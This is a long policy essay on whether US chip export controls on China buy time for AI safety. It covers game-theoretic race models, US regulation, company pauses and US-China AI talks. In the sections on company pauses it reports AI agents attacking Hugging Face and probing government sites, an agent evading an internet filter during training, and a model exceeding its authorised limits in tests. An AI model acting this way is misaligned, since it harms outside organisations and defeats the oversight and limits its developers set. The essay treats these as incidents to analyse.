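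A developer that is hopelessly behind may not stay that way, and the paper predicts that it will become more reckless as it starts to catch up. If the controls hold China back until about 2030 and Chinese chipmakers then improve quickly, the controls might only delay the dangerous period.

Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. They think reducing enmity may work better, because greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), considers a deal in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize for winning is high, such a deal is possible only for some sizes of gap.

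Safety research, which supporters of the controls want the leader to do with its extra time, can also increase the overall risk in this model. In one example with low enmity, both sides hold back their most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If research cuts that chance to just under 17 per cent, both sides start using that version at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Larger improvements make the race safer. A leader that uses its lead to make a modest safety gain and then releases a much more powerful system could leave everyone worse off.

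### Whether a leader would pause

Pausing is a bigger step than taking extra care. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when pausing the development of superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses to make its system safe avoids this risk but is less likely to win.

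The table uses the paper's formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. It shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, before a country prefers to pause. Racing instead of pausing is worth 0.15 on the paper's scale for the lead.

| Lead | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the leader does | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
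|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **0.1** | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| **0.2** | Always | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A larger lead makes the leader much more willing to pause, as Amodei would expect, but makes the laggard less willing. Suppose both countries think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they are level, they might both race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or trust each other and both pause, with none. If one is ahead by 0.2, it pauses and the other races. The laggard then wins about 38 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. The lead therefore clearly lowers the risk if both countries would otherwise have raced, but raises it if they would otherwise have agreed to pause.

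As ChinaTalk argued, a paused leader may also have more time than its lead suggests, because its rivals have less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that is six months behind and gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The numbers are illustrative, but the comparison may be the best support for chip controls in any of the models, because a shortage of chips could matter more once the leader stops.

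That extra time runs out as both countries install more chips. After both had paused for two years, a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up in less than six months. Gan also finds that some rules that slow only the leader can raise the world's total risk, because they give a racing follower time to catch up when the technology is most dangerous.

### Rivals in the same country

Most of these models treat the United States as one player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its two-player race leaves out private companies and smaller states. Roussel and his co-authors also note that each country contains many players with their own aims, such as a governing party that faces a presidential election every four years.

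The teams in the 2013 model can be companies, which is a problem for the lead-time argument because the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, whatever that team's nationality. Suppose every company has an enmity of 0.5, and an American company is 0.05 ahead of another American company and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one. The leader's safety is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 if chip controls push the Chinese company 0.6 behind.

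American companies may mind losing to one another less than China minds losing to the United States. The same algebra works when enmity differs between rivals, but the leader must stay within the lowest limit any of them sets. If the American rival has an enmity of only 0.1, it limits the leader's safety to 0.5. A Chinese company that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9 limits the leader's safety to about 0.33. In this case chip controls would raise the limit, but only until the Chinese company was 0.45 behind. After that, the American rival would set the limit, and a longer lead over China would make no difference.

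The number of teams also matters, because the gap between the top two is usually smaller when there are more teams. The formula in the 2013 paper gives an 86 per cent chance of disaster with six teams and 83 per cent with five, if enmity is at its maximum and teams know one another's capabilities, which vary at random between 0 and 1. Excluding one Chinese company from a field of six would therefore reduce the risk slightly, as would a merger between two American ones.

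Even without a foreign rival, a country's AI companies could still rush because they compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. In the model, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. If one rule set the companies' research effort for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Restraint by a single company achieves much less, because its rivals only partly slow down.

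Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in the model to match them. The model is therefore not evidence that companies really move this fast. It does explain why a lead over China might not make them slow down, because each company gains by arriving before the others and bears only part of the danger it creates. Chip controls don't change either of these facts.

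A domestic rule that bound every American developer would make the country behave more like the single leader in the international models.

### Theft, sabotage and Taiwan

The laggards in these models can only speed up, take risks or wait, but a real government has other ways to respond to a lead it can't match.

A country that is behind can catch up by stealing. Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to an estimate that Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite. Copying a frontier model could erase most of a lead overnight. In the 2013 model, if the lead fell from 0.3 to 0.05 and enmity was 0.5, a leader that learned of the theft would cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.1. By making it harder for China to train its own models, the controls give it more reason to steal American ones, but they also leave it with fewer chips for running a stolen model or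 developing its successor.

A laggard can also sabotage the leader's work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will act to disable projects that threaten them. Stafford and his co-authors reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a very large lead looks safest, but the laggard in their model has no way to attack. A government that can't win the race has the most reason to stop it, so a very large lead could be the most dangerous in practice.

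The threat of sabotage might restrain the leader. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see such deterrence as a promising alternative to racing because it could slow both sides, but they worry that it could also lead to war. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Developers who want to use a long lead safely need excellent security to stop a rival from stealing their models, but that security could leave the rival with only violent ways to stop the developers.

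The controls could also change what China stands to lose in a conflict over Taiwan. As long as Chinese developers can buy chips made by TSMC, a war that destroyed its factories would hurt them as well as their American competitors. If the controls cut them off completely, such a war would set back Chinese AI much less and would greatly reduce the American lead. Chinese leaders have older reasons for wanting Taiwan, and a war would harm China in ways far more serious than the loss of chips, so the controls are unlikely to determine whether China attacks. But they could make a blockade look more attractive in a crisis. Selling China some chips would give it a small stake in keeping the factories running, but would also give up part of the lead the controls are meant to create.

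## What the United States has done with its lead

During four years of chip controls and an American lead, the federal government mostly declined to regulate AI companies and often cited China as the reason. The companies did little to slow their own research until the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Most of their known pauses since then have lasted weeks.

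### What Washington did

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government when they trained one and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving that state AI-related funding. Parts of the plan could help with safety, such as research on understanding and controlling AI models, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. But developers had no duty to take part in the tests or wait for the results.

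Trump explained his reasoning most plainly in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order set up a group of government lawyers to challenge the state laws in court.

The United States was leading the AI race when Trump signed the order. Amodei argues that a lead lets lawmakers regulate without fearing that China will overtake the country, but Trump treated the lead as a reason to leave companies alone. He did so again in September 2026, after Amodei proposed slowing down. Kumari reports that Trump said the country was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", reasoning by which no lead would be large enough to justify slowing down.

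The administration has sometimes been more relaxed about the lead. In the six months to May 2026, it approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to China. Officials who think the United States can't spare a few weeks for safety tests would have to explain why it could risk its lead by selling those chips. David Sacks could answer that selling American chips is how the country wins, but that is no reason to avoid testing American models.

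Officials became more willing to intervene in 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that lets companies volunteer their models for a 30-day cybersecurity review before release but disclaims any power to license them, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Ten days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an order against Anthropic that kept two of its models offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because they thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reports.

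In these two cases the government held back leading American models over a security concern, and China didn't overtake the United States in the meantime. That is some evidence that the lead gives the United States time to be cautious. But officials were improvising. Rasser argues that they fall back on emergency export controls and private pressure because they have no trusted, standard process for judging a model's risks. A lead gives a government time to create such a process, but after nearly four years of chip controls neither Biden nor Trump had finished one.

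On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments for each company:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
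- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that oversees the whole system

These are sensible precautions, and they include a promise to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. But the accord has no government auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four commitments limits how fast a company makes its models more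 capable.

### What the states did

Several states have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers from 2027. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which also requires incident reports. Under California's law, developers still write their own safety plans and don't need the state's permission to train or release a model.

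California's record doesn't quite fit the idea that lawmakers regulate when they feel safely ahead. The governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, when Chinese developers seemed further behind. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many Americans that the lead was small. SB 53 requires much less of companies, which probably explains its success better than anything China did, but worry about China didn't prevent it from becoming law.

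State laws also place the same duties on rival American companies, which a lead over China can't do. Some members of Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Amodei opposed the ban and now wants any federal safety law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and would let federal law override state laws only on the specific matters it already covers.

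### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic has applied the lead-time argument to its own safety policy. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, as Semafor and Transformer reported at the time, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This change has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic stops while an equally capable but less careful company continues, the world gets that company's model and little extra safety. But the condition applies to American competitors as well as Chinese ones, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Chip controls could put DeepSeek two years behind without giving Anthropic the lead it requires, because OpenAI and Google would be as close as before.

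In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies described a similar problem in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause.

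Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for the problem, a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all held back.

### What led to each pause

OpenAI's pauses followed failures of control. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also attributes the pause to the attack, and quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling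 at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the reinforcement learning run restarted.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

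The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and added a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

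UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the delay.

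| Decision | Reason given | Part played by the lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026** | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | None in the stated reason |
| **OpenAI pauses more training, September 2026** | An agent got around an internet filter, or agents probed government sites | None in the stated reason |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026** | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | None in the stated reason |
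| **Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026** | To improve security and alignment | Amodei weighs the delay against it |

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Of the four decisions, this one comes closest to the lead-time argument. But the gap between American companies is smaller than the gap with China, so it limits Anthropic first.

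The July attack at OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

### How much of the lead the companies used

Anthropic's six-week delay was about a fifth of a lead of six to seven months. In early 2025 Amodei had imagined spending six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter, on safety. Measured only by time, the delay looks close to what he had in mind.

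But it may slow dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer slowdown and so might be inclined to find Anthropic's steps small. But postponing one stage of development clearly delays AI less than stopping all of it would.

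Lifland expects the waiting period to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days as AI research sped up, AI that fully automates AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would raise the first delay to about two months and the second to three and a half to five months. All these delay estimates are very uncertain.

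Today's lead is long enough for even a five-month delay, but not for the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for in September, unless China slowed down too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the controls are likely to provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

A delay at one company may not use any of the American lead over China. While Anthropic waits, Google can keep improving its models, so the best American model may stay as far ahead of the best Chinese one as before. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay is a sacrifice for Anthropic, but it gives the world much less extra time than the announcement suggests.

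### Whether rivalry at home used up the slack

On a favourable reading, American companies used the time their lead gave them to take precautions once they could see the danger. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so that software makers could fix flaws in their products first. OpenAI paused after its agents misbehaved, and Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a comparable accident.

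Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time couldn't deceive people, carry out serious cyberattacks or act coherently on their own, so researchers had little to learn from them about those dangers. He writes that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

If he is right, companies lost little by racing through the early years of the controls. But they could have used some of that time to improve security and monitoring, which they can work on without a dangerous model. Anthropic has now fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News, and could presumably have found some of them sooner. A company that waits until it can see a danger also runs the risk that the first clear sign will be a catastrophe.

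On a less favourable reading, competition between American companies used up the room to slow down that the lead over China gave them. Anthropic made pausing depend on a lead over its competitors, and more than a thousand employees said that competition discouraged companies from slowing down alone. Amodei asks companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and says some forms of cooperation would face legal obstacles and need government support. If China were the only serious obstacle to slowing down, American companies would have less need for an agreement among themselves.

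Domestic rivalry better explains the length of the pauses. Companies with a lead of six to seven months over China could have paused for several months. Where the length is known, they paused for weeks, then asked for laws that would bind their domestic competitors. The visible danger better explains why the pauses came in 2026 rather than 2024.

Companies may also overestimate how much caution costs them. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading proves little, especially since Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month.

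### Whether the lead could pay for more

Some analysts think the United States could slow down much more than it has without falling behind. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. This advantage would matter more as AI does more of the research on AI, because a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at once.

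ChinaTalk also suggests, for a different reason, that the United States could regulate its companies without first getting an agreement from China. It argues that each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so American developers who gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than one might expect.

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have less than twice as much as a single Chinese project. He also discusses the risk of the export controls failing during a slowdown. By his argument, the controls contribute to safety because they help preserve the advantage that would allow the United States to slow down. The argument also makes Washington's record harder to excuse, because it has had much of that advantage for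 years.

### Controls abroad and regulation at home

Graylin and Rosenwasser think Washington relies on export controls when it should be regulating AI at home. Writing in July 2026, just after the government lifted its order against Anthropic, they dispute the assumptions that the United States can stay ahead by denying its technology to others and that it can't regulate its own companies because China won't regulate Chinese ones.

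Graylin and Rosenwasser have strong evidence against the second assumption. China introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had been through this process by the end of 2025. Chinese AI still advanced quickly. They also point out that Beijing discouraged its developers from buying the H200, which a country putting the race above everything else would have welcomed.

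Graylin and Rosenwasser exaggerate when they say that China had already matched any caution American companies might show. Chinese reviews deal in large part with what a model says, including about politics, and a model can pass without anyone testing whether it might escape its developer's control. But the reviews do show that a government can inspect models before release without crippling its industry, which American opponents of safety laws have often denied. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that badly designed rules can do harm, and cite Europe's shortage of frontier companies as a warning.

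Their case against the first assumption is weaker. They say the gap with China narrowed despite the controls, and that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. The OpenRouter figures measure popularity, which depends partly on price. The controls could also have slowed China by several months even though the gap narrowed, since it might have narrowed further without them.

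Supporters can reply that the controls preserve the option to regulate later. Suppose Congress passes a safety rule that delays American developers by three months. If they started with a seven-month lead and China kept its usual pace, they would still be four months ahead. A two-month lead would disappear and leave them behind, which would give the rule's opponents a much better argument.

This is a good reason to combine controls with regulation, but not to postpone regulation. The option to regulate has value only if Congress uses it while the United States is ahead and before the most dangerous models arrive. Chatham House says the policy is meant to slow China and give the United States more time to advance its own AI capabilities. Using the time to advance those capabilities brings the dangerous models closer. The three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach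 to the defence bill don't require American developers to test their models.

Congress now has several proposals for using the option. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory tests and the power to block models, and he now also wants evaluators inside every frontier company. On the same day as his November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and he has said why he opposes slowing down.

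## Whether the controls help or hinder safety cooperation with China

Slowing AI development for a year or two would put the United States behind China, unless China slowed down too. Many supporters and critics of the chip controls therefore want some kind of agreement with Beijing, but they disagree about how to get one. On the leverage view, China will negotiate seriously about safety only if it is behind and wants something the United States can give. On the antagonism view, refusing to sell China chips destroys the trust that joint safety work depends on.

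### What each view assumes

The United States could use the controls as leverage by offering to relax them in exchange for safety measures. For example, it could offer to sell China 200,000 H200 chips a year if outside experts could test every Chinese frontier model before its release. Beijing would accept if it valued the chips more than the secrecy it gave up and believed that the sales would continue. Washington would also have to be willing to sell the chips.

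In 2026 it was unclear whether the United States could trade access to chips for Chinese cooperation on safety. Beijing held back imports of H200s that Washington had already approved. American policy on the H20 and H200 had changed so often that a promise to supply chips for five years would have carried little weight. And some people who value the controls as leverage don't want to trade them away. Amodei, for example, wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls. If the United States would never lift a control, China has no reason to make concessions to get it lifted.

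In another version of the leverage view, which involves no chip sales, a country that is far behind may welcome limits it would reject if it expected to win, because it gains when the leader slows down. But if both countries froze their AI at its present level, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports that a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. Amodei had also backed tighter chip restrictions, which made the charge easier to believe.

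The history of nuclear arms control also gives little support to the leverage view. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It agreed to limit its long-range missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. China has long declined to join American and Russian arms talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. States that are behind seem to prefer to catch up before they agree to limits. The comparison is imperfect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb within three years, while Amodei expects China to need 10 to 15 years to match the best chips, so China could lose more by waiting.

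The antagonism view depends on the assumption that Beijing will let anger over chips spoil talks that serve its own interests. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later, though, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed on a statement about AI and nuclear weapons, so a dispute that stops one set of talks doesn't necessarily stop others.

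Some kinds of cooperation probably need more trust than others. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, because a way to send urgent messages is most useful to governments that distrust each other. Data centre inspections are much harder to arrange, because Chinese officials would have to believe that the inspectors were not also gathering information for the next round of chip controls.

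### The talks under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI in November 2023, four weeks after the United States widened its chip controls. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation included Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. A Foreign Ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side.

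Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had firmly objected to American restrictions and suppression in AI, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

A week before the meeting, the United States had revoked some of the licences that still allowed companies to supply Huawei. The Geneva talks fit the antagonism view fairly well, since China used a meeting about AI risk to complain about chips. But Beijing chose a diplomat to lead its delegation, which suggests it already saw the talks as one part of its relations with Washington, and it might have treated them that way even without the controls.

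Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, the United States tightened its controls further by restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. China responded the next day by banning US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

The US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons required little of either government, because neither was known to be planning to let AI launch them, and it included no way to check compliance. But it was a new commitment for China. In May 2024, an American official had publicly asked China to make the same commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made. China did so six months later, while the chip controls were being tightened, so the controls can't have made every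 agreement impossible.

### The dialogue of September 2026

By September 2026 the controls were looser in one important respect than under Biden, because American officials had eased sales of the H200 and similar chips since January. But they had also acted against sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A truce in the trade war had held for most of a year.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for economic talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said they were discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. On 24 September, as Xi began a state visit to Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

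The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

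An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July, broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might mistake it for a US government attack. An American official could use the channel to tell them which company's agents were responsible and when the company had shut them down. This would work only if the company noticed the problem and told its government quickly, and if Beijing believed the explanation. The published announcement doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

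Critics of the controls could point out that the most concrete result of any of these talks came after Washington had eased chip sales. But the Hugging Face attack had also happened by then, and prominent people in American technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. Both governments had new reasons to talk, regardless of the controls.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

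Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security had released its rule on overseas data centres three days earlier, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The timing gave Chinese leaders an obvious occasion to break off safety talks over chips, if they were inclined to do so.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to address AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan, but for their relationship in general, not for AI specifically.

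Bessent then gave more specifics, telling CNBC that both presidents thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These standards differ, because a drone that picks its own target breaks the first but perhaps not the second.

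VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Requiring human approval may not make anyone safer if an officer approves a strike three seconds after a computer suggests it.

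Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump but notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In Shenzhen that week, he had said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

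The meeting produced nothing on chips. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account mentioned them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. In a Fox News interview that week, Trump suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, but he later said he would also accept selling China none.

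Bessent would be the obvious negotiator for a bargain between chips and safety. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes that his department helped write the November rule and that he worked with He Lifeng to create the AI dialogue. But Bessent has kept the two subjects apart, and told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use.

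Beijing stayed friendly because it needed to stop a "spiral" of new export controls and saw Trump as its best hope, according to Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. This gives the leverage view some support, since new controls seem to have made Beijing more eager to please the president. But Beijing was hoping for relief from further controls, and nobody had asked it for safety tests in return.

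China also has leverage. Its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later in November, and its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new rule. The United States has already used chips in this kind of bargaining. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the return of H20 chip sales was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. If Washington trades access to chips for minerals, it can't also use that access to bargain for inspections.

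### Why four meetings can't settle the question

| Meeting | Direction of the controls | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Tightening | Each side stated its concerns |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Tightening | A statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| **Washington, September 2026** | Looser on direct chip sales | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Tightening | An unwritten understanding on military AI and a promise of guardrails |

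The record partly supports both views. The dialogue and incident channel came when chip sales were easiest, which fits the antagonism view, but China made its nuclear commitment while the controls were tightening. An extreme version of the antagonism view, that the controls make cooperation impossible, is clearly wrong.

Beyond that, the record provides little evidence about cause. The presidency changed hands between the second and third meetings, AI became far more capable, and the two countries fought a trade war and then made a truce. The controls were also in force throughout, so there is no meeting without them for comparison.

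Presidents may even ease the controls because they expect a good meeting with China. HeadTopics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters that you don't want to "insult China just before you get there". If so, loose controls and good meetings will go together even if the controls don't affect what China agrees to. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, who suggests that both governments may pick easy subjects such as farm trade to build trust. The agreements on AI also look like easy choices.

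More importantly, neither country had to make major concessions at any of the four meetings. Neither government agreed to delay a model, admit an inspector or limit its computing power. The leverage view is mainly about whether China would make such concessions in exchange for chips, and the United States has never publicly offered that trade. The antagonism view is also most plausible for major concessions, because they require the most trust. Some Chinese scholars see little prospect of broader change. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the summit would not alter America's choice to compete with China, although he considered it the friendliest of the year.

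### How careful Chinese developers are

Without an agreement, how much the controls help safety depends a good deal on how Chinese developers behave on their own. In the earlier example of six developers, excluding the Chinese company did far more good if it was more dangerous than the others.

Chinese companies disclose less about safety than the leading American ones. By one count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories have published results of safety evaluations. The other ten may test their models privately, so the count is a better measure of how much laboratories disclose than of how carefully they test. But outsiders cannot check private tests, and a company has less reason to worry about bad results if it never publishes them.

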